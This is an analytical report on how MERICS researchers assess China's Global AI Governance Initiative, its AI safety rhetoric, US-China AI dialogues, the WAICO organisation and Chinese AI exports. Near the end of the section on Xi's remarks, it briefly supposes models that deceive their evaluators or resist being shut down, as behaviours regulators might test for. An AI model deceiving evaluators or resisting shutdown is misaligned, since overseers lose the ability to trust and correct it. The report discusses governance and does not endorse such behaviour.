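# MERICS on China's Global AI Governance Initiative and AI diplomacy

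## What is MERICS, and what did China propose in 2023?

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a set of principles for governing artificial intelligence internationally. Xi Jinping, China's president, announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023. Chinese diplomats have built on it since, up to the founding of an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. Analysts at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, were studying China's ambitions in AI governance before 2023. They have followed China's AI diplomacy since then and advised Europe on how to deal with those ambitions.

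### A Berlin institute under Chinese sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 and is still its only shareholder. In its entry for di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), a collection of papers by European and Chinese think tanks, MERICS says it has about 20 full-time researchers and is the largest European institute that works solely on contemporary China. According to its *Transparency* page, MERICS had a 2024 budget of just under 4 million euros, of which the foundation paid 52.6 percent. The German government decided that year to add 500,000 euros annually. Project money also comes from several German ministries, the European Commission and two British government departments. Companies and public bodies can buy membership, but the 56 members brought in about 240,000 euros, some 6 percent of the budget.

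The German research ministry directly funds some of MERICS's AI research through the China Tech Observatory, a three-year project. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025), which examines Chinese chips, software and language models, was written for this project. According to its *Governance* page, MERICS refuses money from anyone who seeks to control its findings, keeps sole editorial control, and treats the views in each publication as the authors' alone. These rules protect MERICS's conclusions better than its choice of questions, since a ministry can still steer research toward Chinese technology by funding a project on it.

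The rule on authorship also means that MERICS has no official line on AI governance of the kind a ministry would have, only the views of its analysts. Rebecca Arcesati wrote most of the items on international AI governance on MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page, which lists long reports, short comments, interviews, podcasts, news briefs and articles that staff published elsewhere. She co-leads the institute's programme on science, technology and innovation from its Brussels office and holds a master's degree from Peking University, according to her profile at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The type of publication matters when weighing her judgments, because some pieces are written quickly and others are heavily sourced. Her comment on Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 appeared ten days later, while her 2021 study of Chinese AI ethics has close to seventy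 endnotes.

The Chinese government has also sanctioned MERICS. On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uighurs and other Muslims on a large scale. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) responded by sanctioning ten Europeans and four institutions, including MERICS. It accused them of spreading lies and harming China's sovereignty, barred the individuals and their families from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted business with China for everyone on the list and associated organisations. MERICS (2021) regretted the decision and rejected the allegations. The inclusion of MERICS surprised some observers. Quartz described it as a middle-of-the-road think tank, although one of the scholars Quartz spoke to was about to start a MERICS fellowship.

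In 2025 China lifted its sanctions on members and committees of the European Parliament, according to the Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported that May that the restrictions on MERICS continued. MERICS still has some contact with Chinese institutions through the EU-funded exchange project behind di Carlo's volume, which also includes the China Institute of International Studies, the think tank of the ministry that announced the sanctions. But the sanctions give MERICS a grievance against Beijing and probably make Chinese officials harder to reach.

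### What Arcesati wrote in 2021

Three months after the sanctions, on 24 June 2021, MERICS published its China Monitor 69, Arcesati's *Lofty principles, conflicting interests* (2021), which is the best record of how the institute saw China's role in AI governance before the Initiative. Arcesati argued that Chinese AI ethics came only partly from the top. Ministries, companies, university researchers and sometimes angry consumers all shaped it, and much of the concern was sincere, though it coexisted with mass surveillance. Her sharpest example is Megvii, a facial recognition company that published ethical principles and set up an ethics committee in July 2019. The trade publication IPVM later found evidence that Megvii had developed technology for detecting Uighur faces, and one foreign expert listed as a committee member said he had never joined.

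Arcesati found that China had large ambitions for international AI governance but a limited record. In 2019 its science ministry had called for a broad consensus on an international framework for AI. But China had not joined the Global Partnership on AI, a coalition started by the G7 countries, or adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. She found this unsurprising because both emphasize democratic values and human rights. China had signed the G20's non-binding AI principles, Chinese experts were active at UNESCO, and Beijing had hosted the first meeting of an influential committee on AI standards. Arcesati thought Europe would have to engage with Chinese actors, and should do so knowing that the Chinese government puts political interests above ethical ones.

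She also warned that when the science ministry referred to "human rights", it was not endorsing liberal democratic values, and that by "societal security" it meant stability, with the Communist Party deciding what the collective good requires. That warning is useful for reading the 2023 text. But her account of China's global role did not anticipate the Initiative's main argument, that poorer countries have a right to AI and richer ones are withholding it.

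### The text of the Initiative

Xi chose an audience that would welcome this argument. He announced the Initiative in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme, many of them developing countries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI at home, published the text the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert. China's UN ambassador then forwarded it to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). In early November an official of the Cyberspace Administration proposed using it as a guide for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

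The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has fewer than a thousand words. It consists of three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals, nearly all beginning with "we should" or "we must", and contains no deadlines, technical thresholds or penalties. A summary by the law firm Akin, also titled *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), groups the proposals under development, security and governance.

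On development, the initiative's central claim is that every country has the same right to build and use AI, regardless of its size, power or "social system". Including social systems gives one-party states the same right as democracies. China also asks countries to share AI knowledge, release AI technologies under open-source terms and help developing countries catch up. Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, analysed the text for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The newsletter's editors added that the open-source clause was awkward because China's Cyberspace Administration had recently banned Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open models.

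Policymakers in Brussels or London would find the security proposals familiar. China suggests a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, with stricter management of riskier uses. It says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also calls on governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and on major powers in particular to be prudent about military AI. Other proposals cover privacy, discrimination and ethics reviews. China does not define the risk levels or say who would do the testing or what should happen to a system that fails.

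On governance, the Initiative puts sovereignty first. It says that anyone who supplies AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The Chinese original adds that suppliers should accept that country's legal jurisdiction, a phrase missing from the official English. The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system or social order. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, objects that such clauses put the authority of states above international human rights standards. A duty to obey local law is ordinary, and the EU expects the same of foreign suppliers, but what some local laws require is troubling. Wang notes that China's rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A foreign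 company that complied with such rules would be following the Initiative's sovereignty clause. The Initiative has clauses on privacy and non-discrimination but none on freedom of expression.

China was cautious about institutions. It supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an international body to govern AI, but did not propose creating one. It wanted decisions to rest on consensus and on full respect for differences between national policies, so presumably no government would have to accept a rule it disliked. Huang points out in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the venue matters because developing countries have influence at the UN that they lack in the G7 or the OECD.

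### The chip controls

One day before Xi's speech, the United States had tightened its limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Washington had introduced the controls in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains how the update closed gaps in them. The old rules restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. The bureau dropped that test and restricted any chip that exceeded either a total performance threshold or a new threshold for performance relative to size. Companies headquartered in China would need a licence to buy such chips anywhere in the world, including through foreign subsidiaries. The bureau also extended its licence requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries and put 13 Chinese companies on its trade blacklist. It justified the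 changes by citing China's military modernisation.

Two sentences in the Initiative's proposal on equal rights address this policy. In the first, China opposes drawing ideological lines or forming "exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. In the second, it opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The second closely fits the chip rules, which a single government had imposed. Those rules also reached into third countries, and they worked because a few companies dominate the making of advanced chips. The first is broader and also covers the G7.

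The wording of these sentences predates the previous day's rules. Huang traces it to a November 2022 Chinese position paper, which condemned the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology, and to a July 2023 speech at the UN Security Council, in which China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building small clubs to preserve its dominance. China was responding to a policy that was already a year old, and the new rules made the complaint topical. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi again objected to the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

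### Safety, security and the frontier

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". In debates about AI, "safety" usually means that a system does no unintended harm, and "security" means protection against hostile people or states. Huang noticed that the official English text of the Initiative has "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", and suggested that China might be moving towards more practical concerns. This is weak evidence, because the difference may only reflect a translator's choice. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used both words in its English translation of Xi's July 2026 speech, which promised AI that is "safe, secure and controllable".

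Context is a better guide to whether "safety" or "security" is meant. An English-speaking AI researcher would use "safety" for China's calls for risk-based testing and human control, and "security" for its concerns about terrorists and stolen personal data. The English text also makes "ensuring social security" a condition of AI development. Going by Arcesati's 2021 warning, that phrase most likely refers to public stability as the Party understands it, rather than to welfare benefits such as pensions.

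The Initiative does not use the term "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the Western discussion of AI safety is about these models, particularly the risk of losing control of a system, so that its makers and users cannot direct or stop what it does. Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, China joined the United States, the EU and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a summit in the UK.

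Governments can discuss such risks directly, as Washington and Beijing briefly did during the Biden administration, or leave the discussion to others. In her chapter for di Carlo, Arcesati defines Track 2 dialogues as informal exchanges between influential people who are not government officials. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Track 1.5 dialogues mix officials with outside experts.

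### From the Initiative to a new organisation

Several later documents have names similar to the Initiative's. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 turns the Initiative's principles into proposed measures. The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of 2024 is narrower and concerns helping poorer countries with the infrastructure, skills and institutions that AI requires. Wang dates these and related texts. The Jamestown Foundation describes the Shanghai Declaration of 2024, which came out of the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual event where China presents many of its proposals.

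The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an institution with member states. It is independent under its founding agreement, according to the summary in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), so it is not the UN body that China said in 2023 it was willing to discuss. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nonetheless called it a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

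- 18 October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 23 October 2023: China sends the text to the UN Secretary-General.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI.
- July 2024: The World AI Conference issues the Shanghai Declaration on AI development, safety and governance.
- September 2024: China publishes the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All.
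- 6 July 2025: The BRICS group of emerging economies issues its Leaders' Joint Statement on Global AI Governance.
- 26 July 2025: Premier Li Qiang proposes WAICO at the World AI Conference.
- Late July 2025: China publishes the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries, among them China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, sign the agreement that founds WAICO.
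- 17 July 2026: Xi presents WAICO in his opening speech to the World AI Conference.

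## Does MERICS think China is serious about AI safety?

Rebecca Arcesati has never given a plain yes or no. In November 2023 she thought governments had good reasons to talk with China about dangerous AI models, but she expected little agreement between China and the United States. By 2025 she saw signs that the Communist Party was worrying about more kinds of risk. When Xi spoke publicly in July 2026 about losing control of AI, she said this was new. She did not conclude that he shares the fears of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

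### The brief on Bletchley

MERICS covered the Bletchley summit in *China Essentials* (2023), its news briefing of 9 November. The item is about half a page long and unsigned, apart from a quoted comment by Arcesati.

She began her comment with the participants' shared interest in containing the risks of powerful language models. She thought the British hosts had chosen "the lowest common denominator" so that countries with very different interests and values would come. The outcome supports her view, since the signatories promised to study the risks of frontier models and ways to reduce them but accepted no limits on building them. Even so, China signed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, which is stronger than anything in the Initiative. Arcesati added that other governments should want to understand how China was regulating AI while its companies raced to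 release large models.

In the unsigned part, MERICS described the Initiative as China's attempt to look constructive just as Washington was tightening its chip controls. This is plausible but hard to test, because a government that sincerely wanted international rules would also want to look constructive.

Two further claims are easier to check against later events. MERICS said Chinese government bodies were starting to compete over AI diplomacy, and gave this as one reason to doubt that practical cooperation would follow. Arcesati also advised observers to lower their expectations that China and the United States would "come together on AI safety issues" while they competed over the technology.

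### Who speaks for China?

The Cyberspace Administration had published the Initiative, but Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation to Bletchley. His ministry does not audit algorithms, test models or certify them. In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, had called the Cyberspace Administration the clear leader in Chinese AI governance. It thought that lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and that the science ministry might gain influence, so both bodies had influence to compete for.

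Foreign Ministry officials, rather than either of them, led China's side when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's June 2026 discussion, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* The contributor regretted that China had not put technical experts in charge. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise describes the meeting, which concentrated on military uses, as a mismatch. Foreign ministries often lead talks between governments, so this does not prove that Chinese ministries were competing for control. But it was the second time in seven months that China had given the lead to a ministry that does not test models.

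In February 2025 China gained a single body for such conversations, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders launched it on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit and call it China's version of an AI safety institute, the kind of government-backed body that Britain, the United States and others have set up to reduce AI risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes the association as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

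The British and American institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as in biology or hacking. The Chinese association does no testing of its own, although several of its members do. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and the government included so many institutions that it avoided having to choose among them. That design suggests the 2023 brief had identified a real difficulty. Singer and colleagues judge that the association's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably backs it mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. In 2025, Arcesati similarly took the launch as a sign of China's "appetite to engage", which is much less than a willingness to restrict its own companies.

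It is less clear that rivalry in Beijing held up cooperation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that overlapping agencies and mandates may limit US-China talks more immediately than mistrust does. But its example of poor preparation is Washington, which issued no matching statement when Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal summit result in May 2026. The two-year gap after Geneva was probably due more to American politics than to Chinese ministries. The Trump administration came into office opposed to restrictions on AI developers. At the UN Security Council in 2025, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the US would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

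### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

Arcesati's low expectations held up well for two and a half years. The Geneva meeting had no second round. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva talks with this. But Brookings says the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already favoured human control for its own reasons. If that is right, the statement shows that Washington and Beijing can announce a policy they already share, but gives no reason to think either would make concessions.

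Unofficial contacts continued in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count of twelve Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. The governments themselves returned to talks because of an American model. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, which it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly, and members of the Trump administration began to see a case for some regulation. According to ChinaFile, Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and did not get it. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but China's announcement gave no agenda.

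The first session had taken place by the time Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

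In May, Chinese academics had asked for something like the incident channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposed ways to communicate about such incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted crisis communication, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the US alone had defined. AI Safety in China collected both views. Crisis hotlines have been a standard tool between rival powers since the Cold War, so the similarity doesn't prove that either academic persuaded anyone.

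Neither government agreed to slow anything down, although leading figures in American AI had called for a slowdown in the month before the visit (SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later Bessent said the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained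 how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Arcesati slightly underestimated how much the two countries would meet and issue joint statements, but she was right about measures that would have required either country to give up a technical advantage.

### A longer list of worries

By late 2025, in her chapter on EU-China cooperation, Arcesati was looking at what the Communist Party was telling its own officials. She began with the Third Plenum, the 2024 meeting of the party's Central Committee that called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. At such sessions an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the official summary. Xi called for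 technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", in the wording of the state magazine Beijing Review. Arcesati's most recent example was a non-binding standard from China's most influential AI standards committee, dated September 2025. It covers risks from unemployment to weapons of mass destruction.

She concluded that the party "may be moving away" from an early focus on censorship towards a wider set of risks. Her caution is justified, because much of the April 2025 summary is about technological self-reliance and the use of AI in science, and a specialist writing in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* stressed the party's interest in spreading the technology through the economy. Where the standard mentions "loss of control", the phrase refers to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons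 reaching the wrong people, rather than to losing control of the AI system itself.

But Arcesati also said that Chinese researchers' work on alignment had not yet led to binding standards, and that the "AI+" programme, which promotes AI throughout the economy, had made the government more tolerant of risk, especially after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Some of the new concern did become law. On 28 October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, promising better risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in a chapter on general state actions, so it specifies little about what developers must do. The newsletter also found what appears to be the first central government document to highlight the risk of AI helping to make chemical weapons, but cautioned that the government may have highlighted it to advertise China's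 role in an international workshop on the subject.

### Xi on "loss of control"

Xi's own language about AI risk sharpened in July 2026. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is going wrong. Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In it he called on countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, keep AI "always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

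The passage on risk mostly restated earlier language. Its call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats the April 2025 Politburo session almost word for word. The phrase about loss of control was new, and Arcesati focused on it in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of short expert comments. As far as she knew, Xi had never spoken of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. He had raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January, but outsiders see only summaries of those sessions, whereas this speech was public. MERICS published a further comment by her, *Xi addresses China and the world in rare public speech on AI*, on 27 July.

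Arcesati's caution comes from the vocabulary. "Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) has long been common in Chinese AI policy, and it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is narrower, and she thought it probably referred to AI systems misbehaving. Xi did not specify who might lose control of what. In Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards, but the official English translation drops this "the more, the more" construction. He was linking the danger to the speed of progress, as many Western researchers also do.

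Arcesati thought the best evidence that China worries about the models themselves was the distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But she contrasted this with an essay, published the day before the speech in the party's leading theoretical journal, that treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. The worry that people will hand their judgment to machines is a real one, but it is not necessarily the same as the worry in Western debates, which concentrate on superintelligent systems that could threaten human survival.

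It is also unclear how much weight officials gave the phrase. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the same day, keeps "always under human control" but omits loss of control. This is only a slight reason for caution, because any summary leaves things out.

### Three other readings

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, paid more attention to where Xi placed his remarks on risk. She wrote for DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list, and that Xi had moved it up. She attributed this to Chinese models catching up. While they lagged, Beijing could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate their applications. Now that they are close to the frontier, she argued, Beijing has to show foreign audiences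 that it shares their concerns if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic", and noted that China still requires little of model developers.

In the same speech, Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI despite speculation that safety concerns would end it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, still expected tighter regulation based on the speech, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. The party's interest in stability would be reason enough for this, whatever Xi privately believes about superintelligence.

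The most hopeful reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page collection of statements meant to show that China wants to coordinate. Some of them weaken the case that July 2026 was a turning point. In July 2023, three years before Xi took up the idea, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had already asked the Security Council to prevent "risks beyond human control" and to make sure that people could "press the stop button".

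The collection is weaker evidence of what the leadership believes than it looks, though. MIRI introduces Xi's sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control, which is more specific than what he said. Several of the most alarming quotations come from scientists such as Yi Zeng, who has spoken of human extinction but does not speak for the government. The collection includes no Chinese rule that restrains a developer. It also dates the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association to June 2025, four months after the Paris launch. MIRI is asking whether China would negotiate, and a government can be willing to do so without fearing superintelligence. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which is closer to Arcesati's reading.

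Arcesati proposed watching whether Xi's words led to faster technical safety research or to a tighter grip on the industry. But stricter rules could come from concern about safety or from a desire for control, and Schaefer expects them anyway. The content of the rules would be better evidence than their strictness or more speeches. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese institutions already test models both for outputs that harm the country's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. If regulators also required developers to test whether a model deceives its evaluators or resists being shut down, and blocked the release of models that failed, that would be strong evidence that they shared the researchers' worry. Lu's suspicion of opportunism would look right if China kept producing statements and dialogues for foreign audiences while asking little of its own developers.

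China's handling of open models is another test of its concern for safety. Arcesati mentioned media reports that China might restrict access to them, but could not tell whether the reason was safety or a fear of leaking technology. Leakage would seem the likelier reason if Chinese companies could still use a model freely while foreigners could not, and safety if the model was withheld in China too.

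If China accepted a limit on its own models that other countries could verify, that would be decisive evidence for MIRI's reading. Beijing's dismissal of a slowdown in September 2026 is only weak evidence against it, because Trump had also rejected the idea and China had no partner willing to slow down with it.

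## What does MERICS think China gains from its AI diplomacy?

MERICS analysts think China's AI diplomacy wins acceptance abroad for the way China governs AI at home and helps Chinese companies win customers. Those customers' reliance on Chinese technology may also give Beijing influence over norms. Rebecca Arcesati described China's search for acceptance in November 2023, when it had done little beyond launching the Initiative. MERICS made the argument about exports in September 2025, after China had taken its ideas through the UN General Assembly and proposed its own organisation.

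### From New York to Shanghai

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States led and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored. It called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and asked governments to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for risks. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, with American support and more than 140 sponsors. It urged rich countries to share knowledge and transfer technology so that poorer countries could benefit equally. Both resolutions passed by consensus, are non-binding and concern civilian uses (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

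The Chinese resolution also asks for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American policy did not foster one and attacked a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, Correa (2024) called the resolution a significant step and considered its support for open models crucial because such models can help countries, especially developing ones, build and use AI.

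A few days later, the World AI Conference issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). Much of it repeats the Initiative, including risk-based testing and respect for each country's laws. But it also covers jobs and public consultation, and asks AI suppliers to observe "applicable international law" as well as local law. On paper, this partly addresses Wang's objection that China puts the authority of states above international standards.

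The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) is more practical. It proposes data centres, joint laboratories, shared datasets and training for poorer countries, as well as a "unified computing power standard system". It calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The plan has thirteen points but no budget or deadlines.

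Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the same day, and 29 countries founded it in Shanghai a year later. Eight more joined soon after the signing. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council makes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and any state may join. WAICO's three tasks are to build AI capacity in developing countries, match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and support the UN. SESEC lists 37 members, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia).

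No EU country is on the list, and neither are the United States, Britain, Japan or India. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's alignments as possible reasons India stayed out, and warns that it risks isolation. Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia joined. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026. China was the first member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and WAICO was not yet fully operational.

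### China's own explanation

Beijing presents this as help for countries that might otherwise miss out on AI. Fu said China proposed its resolution because the gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening, and because the UN is the most representative forum. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close that gap.

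China is open about its commercial interest. The Action Plan lists "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry" among the ways to help developing countries, and one of WAICO's three tasks is similar. A government can want to sell its technology and also want poorer countries to have it, and a country that buys cheap AI and finds it useful also benefits.

WAICO is harder to reconcile with what China says about the UN. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the world has "only one system and one set of rules", with the UN at its core. Less than two years later he signed the agreement for WAICO, which operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) expects Beijing to build agreement among WAICO's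 members and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

### Acceptance for China's rules at home

Arcesati gave her explanation to Euronews in the week after the Bletchley summit. China has a specific agenda in bodies such as the UN, she said, and would like to "legitimise its own domestic approach to AI governance". Under that approach, individual rights count for little whenever state security needs protection, which makes it hard for liberal democracies to engage with China. She was much more hopeful about contacts between companies and engineers, according to Pitchers, in *Can the EU and its allies cooperate with China on AI safety standards?*

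The best test of her claim is *Framing AI at the UN*, a study from the University of Lodz in Poland. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) collected 794 documents containing speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, marked passages by theme, and counted how often AI appeared with each of the other themes. Of 412 pairings, 40 percent were with development, 29 percent with governance, 13 percent with security, and less than 2 percent with criticism of the West or of "hegemony". They found that Chinese diplomats avoided discussing surveillance and enforcement, and left terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred" largely undefined.

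This supports a modest version of Arcesati's claim. If nobody defines "people-centred", a government that uses AI to watch its citizens can call its policy people-centred, and other governments can endorse the phrase without approving of the surveillance. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło call the vagueness deliberate and say it protects China from outside scrutiny. But a count of themes can't show intent, and diplomats from most countries speak vaguely at the UN and avoid mentioning their own governments' worst practices.

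The resolutions fit her claim less well. China co-sponsored an American resolution that calls on states to safeguard human rights, and according to Correa the Chinese resolution also calls for AI that respects them. Neither legitimises putting state security first. China did gain a second resolution focused mainly on development, which makes its human rights record less prominent. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants to avoid outside interference in its domestic affairs.

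### The argument from exports

MERICS gives its fullest account of the commercial gains in a short item in its September 2025 briefing, *China-India relations + Exporting Chinese AI + Economic involution*. It wrote the item in response to "AI Plus", China's programme for spreading AI through its own economy. It noted that Beijing also wanted to spread Chinese AI abroad, and linked this to the Action Plan. MERICS argues that China supplies infrastructure, technology and training to "lock in the market dominance" of companies such as Huawei, while building support in international bodies for the Communist Party's state-led approach.

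Arcesati, whom the briefing quotes, linked the commercial and political aims more closely. She warned that democracies could "sleepwalk" into a world where entire countries rely on the Chinese AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Democracies would then lose commercial, geopolitical and normative influence, as she thought they had with telecommunications networks. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, has since described China's strategy similarly, as relying on open models, low costs, infrastructure and cooperation with the Global South.

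MERICS wrongly wrote in the briefing that the White House had released its AI Action Plan weeks before China released its own. The gap was only "a few days", according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The mistake does not affect MERICS's argument, which depends on the claims that poorer countries want what China offers, that accepting it makes them dependent, and that this dependence gives Beijing influence over norms.

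### Do poorer countries want Chinese AI?

Governments want help with AI. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026 held six months of consultations beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The ranking covers governments of all kinds and is not about any particular supplier, so it shows a demand that China could meet rather than a preference for China.

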